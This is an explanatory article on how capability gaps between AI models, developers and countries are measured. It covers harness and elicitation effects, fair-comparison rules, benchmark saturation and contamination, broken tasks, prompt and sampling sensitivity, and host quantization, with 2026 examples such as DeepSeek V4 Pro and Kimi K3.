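# Measuring capability gaps between AI models, organizations and countries

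## What a capability gap is and what has to be held equal

A capability gap is the difference in measured performance between two artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or between the organizations or countries that build them, under stated test conditions. Companies use these measurements to choose a model, and governments use them to judge how far rival countries have come and how soon abilities that only a few firms can offer today will be widely available. Evaluators report gaps in units such as percentage points on a test, places in a ranking and months of delay. Consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published for comment in January 2026.

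In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimates that spring of how far it trailed the best American models varied widely. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind based on its own tests, but judged it about as capable as American models only two months old based on DeepSeek's published results. DeepSeek itself estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model trailed by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a commentator read the same document as showing a gap of roughly half a year. These estimates differed in their choice of tests, testing conditions and way of counting months.

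### Models, systems and benchmarks

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called parameters or weights; V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers charge by the token, and evaluators also set usage limits in tokens. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as V4 Pro, but users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through its developer's service. The frontier consists of the most capable models available at a given date, so it moves whenever someone releases a stronger one.

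By itself, a model only produces text. To repair software or search the web, it needs a harness (many researchers say scaffold), the software that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 configurations of model and harness, adds that the harness determines how errors are returned to the model and when the model retries. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses, and people run other companies' models in both. A model and its harness together form a system, or an agent if it works through many steps on its own.

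A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that the model has to fix. Two defects can make a benchmark useless for comparing models. Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. Saturation means that the best models all score near the maximum, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

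### A score is a function of its conditions

A leaderboard prints one number beside a model's name, which invites the reader to treat that number as a property of the model, like its size. It is more accurate to write the score as a function of six things:

S = f(M, E, H, B, T, G)

- M is the model, meaning the weights themselves.
- E is elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get a model's best performance by prompts, settings, tools or further training. One such setting, reasoning effort, controls how much text the model works through before it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, V4 Pro scored 7.7% with reasoning switched off, 34.5% at high effort and 37.7% at maximum effort, by DeepSeek's figures.
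- H is the harness with its tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).
- B is the budget, the tokens, time or money that the system may spend on a task. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to come out lower than other evaluators', and CAISI names its token budget as one likely reason, beside its system prompt and its harness.
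- T is the task set. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex beat Anthropic's Opus 5 running in Claude Code in biology, by 54.46 to 51.52. In chemistry and materials science Opus 5 led by 67.59 to 61.18.
- G is the grader, the program, person or second model that decides what counts as a correct answer, together with the formula for adding up the results. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, CAISI reported the mean over tasks, which differs from the benchmark's official formula.

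*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* points out that readers use the same number in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a forecast of how an agent will perform in use.

The conditions would matter little for gaps if they shifted every model's score by the same amount. Suppose the score were a sum, a(M) + h(H), of a part due to the model and a part due to the harness. Then the gap between models A and B would be a(A) − a(B) in any harness, because h(H) cancels. The difference between two harnesses would also be the same for every model. *SciWorkBench* ran four models under both Claude Code and Codex and found that this difference depended strongly on the model. One of them, Seed2.1 Pro, did better in Codex in biology and in chemistry and materials science, but better in Claude Code in physics.

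*Harness-Bench* (2026) measures this effect with ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. For each pair, the researchers took the score, subtracted the model's average over all harnesses and the harness's average over all models, and added back the overall average. The result would be zero if the model and the harness each added a fixed amount to the score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored −6.95 in Claude Code on this measure, about seven points worse than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. The figure depends somewhat on which models are included, and it shrank to −6.06 when the researchers dropped one other model from the comparison.

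The choice of harness can change model rankings much more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, with higher values for closer agreement. It reports 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. Both estimates are rough, but their 95% intervals (0.631 to 0.947 and 0.004 to 0.577) do not overlap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one model's results varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the results of twelve models in one harness varied by 16.8. Most of those figures come from single runs, but they suggest that a fifteen-point gap between two models would usually survive a change of harness and that a three-point gap might well not.

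### Three rules for a fair comparison

Since the conditions do not cancel, a gap has no value until someone says how to choose them. Let c(M) stand for the elicitation, harness and budget that model M receives. The capability gap between A and B is then

gap(A, B) = f(A, c(A), T, G) − f(B, c(B), T, G)

where one stated rule determines both c(A) and c(B). The task set and the grader are the same on both sides. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, draws the line in the same place. Evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders. How strictly they standardize the prompts and settings that produce those outputs depends on what they want to learn. Three rules cover most of what evaluators do in practice.

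Under common conditions, every model gets the same prompt, harness and budget, so c(A) = c(B). This rule is for comparing the models themselves, because differences in conditions can't explain the result. CAISI came close to it when evaluating V4 Pro. It gave every model the same harness and token budgets, but followed the developer's recommendations for V4 Pro's system prompt and other settings.

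The rule can still be unfair, because identical treatment can suit one model better than another. For example, V4 Pro retains its earlier reasoning through a long task if the harness returns tool call results in the format meant for them. Some harnesses, including Terminus, return those results as user messages, and DeepSeek warns that its models may then lose this benefit. Running every model in Terminus could therefore put V4 Pro at a disadvantage. The choice of harness can change scores considerably, as with Claude Opus 4.5, whose score differed by 9.5 points between a standardized harness and Claude Code.

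Best effort gives each model the setup that suits it best, so c(M) is the c that maximizes f(M, c). The setups differ, but the same rule selects them for both models. This measures what a determined user could get out of each model, which matters for misuse because a capable attacker will not stop at the default settings. NAAIMES notes that a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

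Evaluators never find a model's true maximum performance, and they seldom search equally thoroughly on both sides of a comparison. A developer understands its own model best. DeepSeek, for example, had a standard template for mathematics problems and another for V4 Pro at maximum effort, which asks for a rigorous proof along with the answer. Giving each model its own developer's harness may not make the comparison fair, since *Finding the Right Fit* reports that such harnesses have an advantage in some settings but not in others. If an evaluator tries seven harnesses on the test tasks and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. *Harness-Bench* does this when it compares using one harness for all models with choosing one for each, and it keeps tasks that share a grading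 template on the same side of the split.

Under equal cost, each model gets the best setup that a fixed sum of money will buy. This comparison is useful to buyers, and it reveals waste that the other two rules can miss. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes one model listed at 57.8% on a public benchmark of command-line tasks in one harness and at 52.1% in another, which used 65 times as many input tokens. An evaluator can also hold the result fixed and compare the costs, as CAISI did for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar measured ability. On the tasks that both solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

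Comparing models at equal spending is unfair because a price reflects the seller's margin, discounts and hardware as well as the model, and it can change overnight while the weights stay the same. The evaluator also has to choose a budget, and a different budget can change which model wins.

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. The model Alder costs $2 per million tokens, and the model Birch costs $8. Alder works well in almost any harness, while Birch needs many tokens and a harness built for it. The same grader scores both on the same hundred tasks.

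| Rule | Conditions | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | Same simple harness, 500,000 tokens per task | 60% | 52% | Alder by 8 |
| Best effort | Best harness found for each, 1 million tokens per task | 64% | 71% | Birch by 7 |
| Equal cost | Best setup for $1 per task | 61% | 45% | Alder by 16 |

Birch's score drops sharply in the last row because a dollar buys it only 125,000 tokens, a quarter of what Alder gets. At $8 a task, the equal-cost rule gives the same result as the best-effort rule, with Birch ahead. Every row is correct, but a headline saying that Alder leads by eight points would be useless to a company that can afford Birch's harness and running costs.

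### Gaps in score, in rank and in time

The same comparison can be expressed in points, places in a ranking, or months, and these measures have different properties. A gap in score is the most direct because it is the difference the formula defines. However, points on one benchmark do not translate into points on another, and few readers know whether an eight-point gap is large.

A gap in rank is easier to grasp but much less stable. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. In July 2026 it also ranked third on the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth there because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology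 gap with US* (2026). Rank also doesn't show how far apart models are, since third place may be just behind second or far below it.

A gap in time is how long the follower trails the leader. It can be measured backward, to the date when the frontier first reached the follower's present level, or forward, to the date when the follower will reach the frontier's present level. Time is the unit policymakers quote most readily, but it is the furthest removed from the measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on this index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points, yet Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at four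 months. Part of the difference comes from the counting rule, which treats an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

### From a gap between models to a gap between countries

So far A and B have been models, but news reports more often compare the organizations or countries behind them. An organization's level at a given date is usually the score of its best model, and a country's level is the score of the best model that any of its organizations has made. The gap between two countries therefore often depends on two companies and which models they have chosen to release. It also depends on all the choices of conditions described above. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares two measures of the American lead over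 China. CAISI's chart shows the lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding roughly steady.

The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though writers often conflate the two. They overlap heavily because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's table has plenty of exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American models with open weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a Chinese model available only through a service.

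The models a country's developers can make also differ from the models its companies can use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, firms anywhere can build on them. The Decoder noted that Cursor, a maker of coding tools that competes with Claude Code, based its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Cursor can offer this model for far less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for theirs.

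## Choosing the tasks

Even when two models get the same prompts, harness and budget, the choice of tasks can change the size of the gap between them, and sometimes which model is ahead. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 on its index and Moonshot AI's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, at 57. A month later Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the average of four benchmarks of software engineering, research and knowledge work, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

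The testing conditions differed somewhat between those two comparisons. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analyst writing as scaling01 came closer to changing only the tasks, by counting months the same way on two indexes. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI figure is less certain, because scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score from early results on a handful of benchmarks.

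### Saturation

A model's odds of success are its expected number of successes per failure. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and a score of 80% means odds of 4. Suppose that model B always has ten times the odds of model A, so that the difference in ability stays fixed while the difficulty of the test changes. Item response theory, the method behind the ECI, relies on a similar assumption.

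Suppose B's odds of success are ten times A's on two benchmarks. On a hard one where A scores 50%, A's odds are 1 and B's are 10, so B scores 91%. On an easy one where A scores 97%, A's odds are about 32 and B's are about 323, so B scores 99.7%. The same difference in ability appears as a gap of 41 points on the first benchmark and less than 3 on the second.

| A's score | A's odds | B's odds | B's score | Gap in points |
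|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 24% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 76% | 52 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 98.9% | 8.9 |
| 97% | 32.3 | 323 | 99.7% | 2.7 |

A given difference in ability produces the widest gap in scores when the two scores lie equally far above and below 50%. A test that is too hard therefore hides differences, as does one that is too easy. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, separates the leaders from the rest very well, with GPT-6 Astra at 63%. But most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran on it scored under 10%, so it is a poor guide to their order.

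When models score near the top of the scale, a few wrong entries in the answer key can hide the difference between them. On a test with 200 questions, scores of 97% and 99.7% differ by about five questions. Comparing failure rates (3% against 0.3%) would in principle show the tenfold difference, but the stronger model would be expected to fail fewer than one of the 200 questions, which is too few to estimate its failure rate.

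By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier set of command-line tasks, so a better model could beat it by at most 8.6 points. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.1 at 52.0%, GPT-6 Astra at 59.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.9%.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that a single set of benchmarks shouldn't be used to measure all historical models, because each benchmark was designed to separate the models of its own period. They use a different basket for each of three eras and rescale every benchmark so that the era's best result counts as 100. The rescaling makes benchmarks easier to average, but it doesn't undo saturation, since 97% and 99.7% become 97.3 and 100. Gaps in points also remain hard to compare across eras. The gap between open and closed models was 35.8 points at the start of the first era and 12.1 at the start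 of the second, but the two eras used different tests, with different amounts of room for higher scores.

### Contamination

Saturation narrows the gap between any two strong models, whereas contamination can raise one model's score more than the other's. A model that has memorized a share q of the tasks and solves the others at a rate p scores q + (1 − q)p. Suppose the leader can solve 60% of a benchmark without memorization and the follower 50%. If only the follower has memorized 20% of the tasks, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the gap disappears. If both have memorized 20%, they score 68% and 60%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

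The usual way to detect memorization is to write new tasks of the same kind and see which models do worse on them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school mathematics problems. They wrote a new set, GSM1k, and matched its difficulty to the original using measures such as how often people solved the problems and how many steps a solution took. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several families of models did worse at almost every model size, while many frontier models showed hardly any drop. The matching was essential because harder problems would lower every model's score even without memorization. For the same reason, differences between models in the size of the drop are better evidence of memorization than the drop itself.

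Competitions provide fresh problems without evaluators having to write them. MathArena, which began in 2025, runs models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, before the problems can enter training data. Its researchers found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American school contest that developers had been using as a benchmark. In 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

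Testing a model on fresh tasks of the same kind can miss that its ability is narrow. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can raise a public benchmark score by building training environments that closely mimic its tasks. A model trained this way has not memorized the answers and may do well on new tasks in the same format, but its ability may not extend to related kinds of work. To detect this, an evaluator has to change the kind of task as well as the individual items.

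Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on tests whose tasks or answers it keeps private. On 4 September 2026, it doubled their share of the index's weight from 20% to 40%, partly, it said, to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share reached 45% a few days later and 60% in late October. One of the October changes removed the questions that had been public from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, along with those that had become too easy. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost far more than the rest. These falls give only a rough idea of how much public exposure had raised scores, because removing the easy questions would also have lowered them.

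### The price of private tasks

Outsiders cannot check a private test for errors. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the current index, consists of 132 private tasks from Cognition, a company that sells its own coding agent. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, so correct work can score zero if one of those checks is wrong.

Private tasks are also expensive to write, so there may be few of them. Another 15% of the index comes from AA-Briefcase, a simulation of long office projects. It has 91 tasks, but Artificial Analysis lists only four scenarios for them, and each model attempts every task once. A model that happens to suit those four projects gains an advantage even if it is no better at office work in general.

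Even secret tasks can leak. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them. An open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines, so when the two are compared, the risk of leaks comes mainly from testing the closed model.

Publishing a sample of a private test lets outsiders judge the quality of its questions. Artificial Analysis released a subset of AA-Omniscience, calibrated so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public sample than on the private set, while other models do not, its developer has probably trained on the sample.

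### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish when they announce a model. Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These American models had come out only 49, 7 and 37 days earlier, respectively, so at face value Kimi K3 was close to the frontier.

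The set contained 12 benchmarks for vision, 12 for agents, 8 for coding and only 3 that Moonshot AI grouped under reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 found no serious mathematics test in it, nor any for long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The first independent results were weakest in mathematics. In early runs by Epoch AI, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

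A count of wins depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the list includes. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, and adding three that it lost would have made the result a tie. The count also doesn't measure performance in any single domain. Kimi K3 could have won anywhere from 7 to 19 of the 23 non-vision benchmarks, depending on how many of the 12 vision benchmarks it won.

This is weak evidence that Moonshot AI hid bad results. Its model did not beat Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks it published, and developers naturally feature the work a model is built for. Kimi K3 also had real strengths. According to scaling01, it led an independent ranking of web page design and tied for first with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests writing efficient code for graphics processors. The 35 results support the claim that its coding was comparable to that of current American models, but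 they cannot support a claim about overall capability, even if every number is accurate. Self-reported numbers also have biases. V4 Pro, for example, had looked closer to the frontier on its developer's published results than on CAISI's tests.

### One index before and after a change of tasks

An independent evaluator's choice of tasks matters just as much. Artificial Analysis replaced several parts of its index in early September 2026 and scored many of the same models before and after the changes. On 4 September it dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. Days later, version 4.3 moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced a simulation of bank customer service with a test of automating office software.

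Artificial Analysis (2026) published the earlier scores for the closed leaders on 1 September. Kimi K3's score of 60 comes from the August article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro come from a note by Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In its announcement on X, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 44 on version 4.3. In the table, a positive gap means the first model leads.

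| Pair | Scores before | Gap before | Scores on v4.3 | Gap on v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | 66, 63 | 3 | 53, 51 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 66, 61 | 5 | 53, 47 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 | 66, 60 | 6 | 53, 44 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 66, 53 | 13 | 53, 36 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 52, 53 | −1 | 38, 36 | 2 |

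The changes in the first two rows are too small to interpret, because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores to whole numbers, which can shift the difference between two gaps by almost two points. The other three changes are larger than that. Anthropic's lead over the Chinese models grew by three or four points, and Luna went from just behind DeepSeek's model to just ahead of it.

Harder tasks alone would not have caused this change. All of these scores lie between 36 and 66, where a fixed odds ratio produces nearly the same gap in points at any difficulty. If the index behaved like a simple success rate, extra difficulty would have widened the six-point gap with Kimi K3 to about six and a half points. Most of the change must therefore come from the new mix of tasks and weights, or from repairs to the grading that Artificial Analysis made in the same week. The repairs probably played a small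 part, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point when it changed its grading models and updated one benchmark in August.

The index had changed in much the same way in the spring. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 points, Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) moved the index towards tasks for agents, and the same three models scored 55, 43 and 44. Kimi K2.6 went from six points behind GPT-5.5 to twelve, and from two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to one point behind.

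The largest shift came with version 5 on 27 October, when the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That margin is 12 points only if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as open-weight, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. The best models that anyone could download trailed the leader by 26 points.

Part of the widening came from removing easy questions. For CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis kept 40 of 70 questions, removing the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining questions and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full set would be about 15 points.

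The domain of the tasks seems to explain more of the wider gap than whether the tasks are private. The individual results don't fit well with the idea that private tests exposed open models trained to do well on public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed furthest on two public benchmarks, by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam. It led every other model on another public benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

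News reports tend not to separate the effects of such revisions from real progress. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, and mentioned that a change of method had moved Chinese models down. It named AA-Omniscience as one of the added tests, but that test already had the same 15% weight in version 4.3. Twelve points of the 18-point gap were present on the day version 5 appeared. The other six came later, mostly because Anthropic had released a stronger model.

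### Broken tasks

Some benchmark tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which its own models competed, and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark.

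If a share b of the tasks is impossible to pass, a model that solves a share p of the rest scores (1 − b)p. The measured gap between two models is then (1 − b) times the true gap. With b at 16.4%, models that solve 70% and 60% of the other tasks score 58.5% and 50.2%, so a ten-point gap becomes 8.4 points. The ranking doesn't change, and anyone who knows b can correct the gap.

The distortion is worse when some models pass the broken tests. The original fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a model that has memorized one can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. Suppose the weaker model has memorized enough to pass half of the broken tasks. Its score rises 8.2 points to 58.4%, level with the stronger model's. Even without memorization, a test that accepts only one of several sound designs favours whichever model tends to write code most like the original programmer's.

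The audit looked only at tasks that models tended to fail, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept wrong ones. The 16.4% figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of faulty tasks. Fixing only the tests that are too strict raises every model's score and leaves the lenient ones in place.

OpenAI later found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro too, a newer and harder benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues called it "popular and problematic" and used a different benchmark, DeepSWE, in their comparison. Auditors could find these faults because they could read the tasks. If the benchmarks had been wholly private, the errors would have kept affecting scores until the owners noticed them.

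### Deciding before the scores are in

The evaluator should first state the domain, the kind of work the conclusion will be about. A government worried about cyberattacks learns little from 12 vision benchmarks. scaling01 makes a similar complaint about the Artificial Analysis index, which in July gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. scaling01 prefers to call the index a measure of everyday usefulness. Once the domain is set, the evaluator can judge whether a proposed task belongs to it without knowing which model the task favours.

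Next, the evaluator commits to the suite by publishing the tests, their weights and the scoring rules before running the first model. For private tasks, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Cloutier and colleagues say they chose their benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity", and a reader can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have kept Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5.

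A fixed test suite eventually saturates, and Artificial Analysis faced this problem. It says that it held back updates to keep its index stable through major launches, then decided that the frontier was moving too quickly to wait. The first September revision came three days after it published Fable 5.1's score. Nothing suggests that it meant to help anyone, and it had been planning version 5 for months, but by then it knew how the leading models did on the old tests. An evaluator can avoid doubts about whether known scores influenced a change by announcing its replacement rule in advance, for example that a test leaves the suite once the best model passes 90%. It can also run the same models on the old and new suites and publish both gaps.

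The replacement rule should not depend on how particular models answered particular questions, as CritPt's did. If the questions that seven chosen models always solve are removed, the remaining ones are those that at least one of the seven failed, sometimes by bad luck. The seven then score lower on the remaining questions than they would on new questions of the same difficulty, which can make another model look closer to them than it is.

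A good suite mixes public tasks, which outsiders can audit, with held-out tasks that developers could not have trained on. The evaluator reports the two scores separately so that readers can see whether a model's ranking depends on the public tasks.

Domains should have separate scores for the same reason. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index has nine evaluations with six different leaders, and the twelve-point gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro is an average over tests that Kimi leads and tests on which it trails by about thirty points. Raschka's online gallery of model designs shows each model's profile across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability beside its total. A single benchmark may also need to be split. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond by 68% to 64%. The two models tied at 78% on the reasoning questions, which make up half the test, and Opus 5.5 led by 58%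 to 50% on the knowledge questions, which make up the other half. If the share of knowledge questions were w, the overall gap would be 8w points, so the four-point gap depends on the designers' choice to set w to one half.

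## Prompts, model settings and elicitation effort

Once the tasks are fixed, someone still has to decide how to word each question, how long the model may think, how to pick each word from the model's probabilities, and how precisely to store the weights. The developer makes many of these choices for a closed model, but whoever runs an open-weight model has to make them, so it is easy to get comparisons between the two kinds wrong.

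### Prompt wording and format

Evaluators have often tested models by putting a few solved examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting. In a study first released in 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of such prompts without changing their meaning. Open models could be highly sensitive to these changes, according to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and Sclar and colleagues warned that testing with a single format can misrepresent a model's quality. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

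Rewording a question can also change whether a model solves it. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a language model rewrite 1,500 problems from three benchmarks, for example by swapping names, adding a persona or reordering the information. A second model threw out any version whose answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight open-weight models answered the originals and the rewritten versions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the strongest of the eight, solved 94.8% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded, but got every version right for only 38.0% of them.

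That drop looks more alarming than it is because the test is so strict. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. The 38.0% is therefore of little use for estimating how much the score would change from one sensible wording to another.

Prompt wording affects a measured capability gap only if it favours one model over another, and the evidence for that is weaker. Thakur and colleagues found that the same kinds of rewording tended to lower accuracy most across models, so part of the effect, but not all of it, cancels when two models get the same prompt. On GSM8K, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B beat Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by 86.2% to 82.6% in the original wording, but the share of problems solved under every wording was higher for Llama, at 18.8% against 15.2%. The margins of error on these scores are roughly 2 to 4 points,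 so neither lead is secure.

All eight models were small, with at most 34 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier. *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference between two prompts on three reasoning models. However, it measured how well the models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, not how many problems they solved.

### Chat templates, sampling and reasoning effort

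People send a model a list of messages, but the model reads a single string of tokens. A chat template is a short program that converts the messages into that string, adding markers that show who is speaking and describing the tools the model can use. Developers train each model on one exact format, and a server that uses a slightly different one can make the same weights worse at calling tools. An engineer ran into this problem while running Kimi K2 in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and trying to match the near-perfect tool use of Moonshot AI's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 with later versions of the chat template.

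Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. The model assigns a number z to every token that could come next, and token i then has the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens j. Suppose that one token has a z of 2 and another a z of 1. At a temperature of 1 the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second, and at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks the likeliest token. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

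Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering, and checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

Using a single temperature for every model can therefore handicap some of them. Thakur and colleagues used a temperature of 0 throughout so that random sampling would not affect their results. In their tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics, against 87.6% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the newer model did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scoring 72.0% against 68.0%. It is unlikely to be that much worse at primary-school mathematics. The temperature or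 another fault in the setup may have caused the 40-point gap, and evaluators should check a gap that large before reporting it.

Under its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses the temperature that a model's developer recommends, or 0.6 for reasoning models whose developers recommend none.

Reasoning effort is harder to standardize, because developers name their settings differently and "high" on one model may not mean the same amount of reasoning as "high" on another. In its tests of V4 Pro, CAISI ran the two OpenAI models at "xhigh" and V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at "max". Running every model at its top setting is a clear rule but expensive to follow.

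### One model on many servers

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. To save memory and time, these hosts often quantize the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits. A model the size of V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits. The rounding slightly changes the model's computations. Most answers are unaffected, but errors can accumulate over long reasoning.

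In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began measuring how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference and gives every host the same three tests, which cover tool calling, hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam and recall from long documents. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, limited answer length so tightly that the model hit the limit before it finished reasoning. The most restrictive of them scored half the reference or less on the hard questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. However, most hosts of V4 Pro matched the reference.

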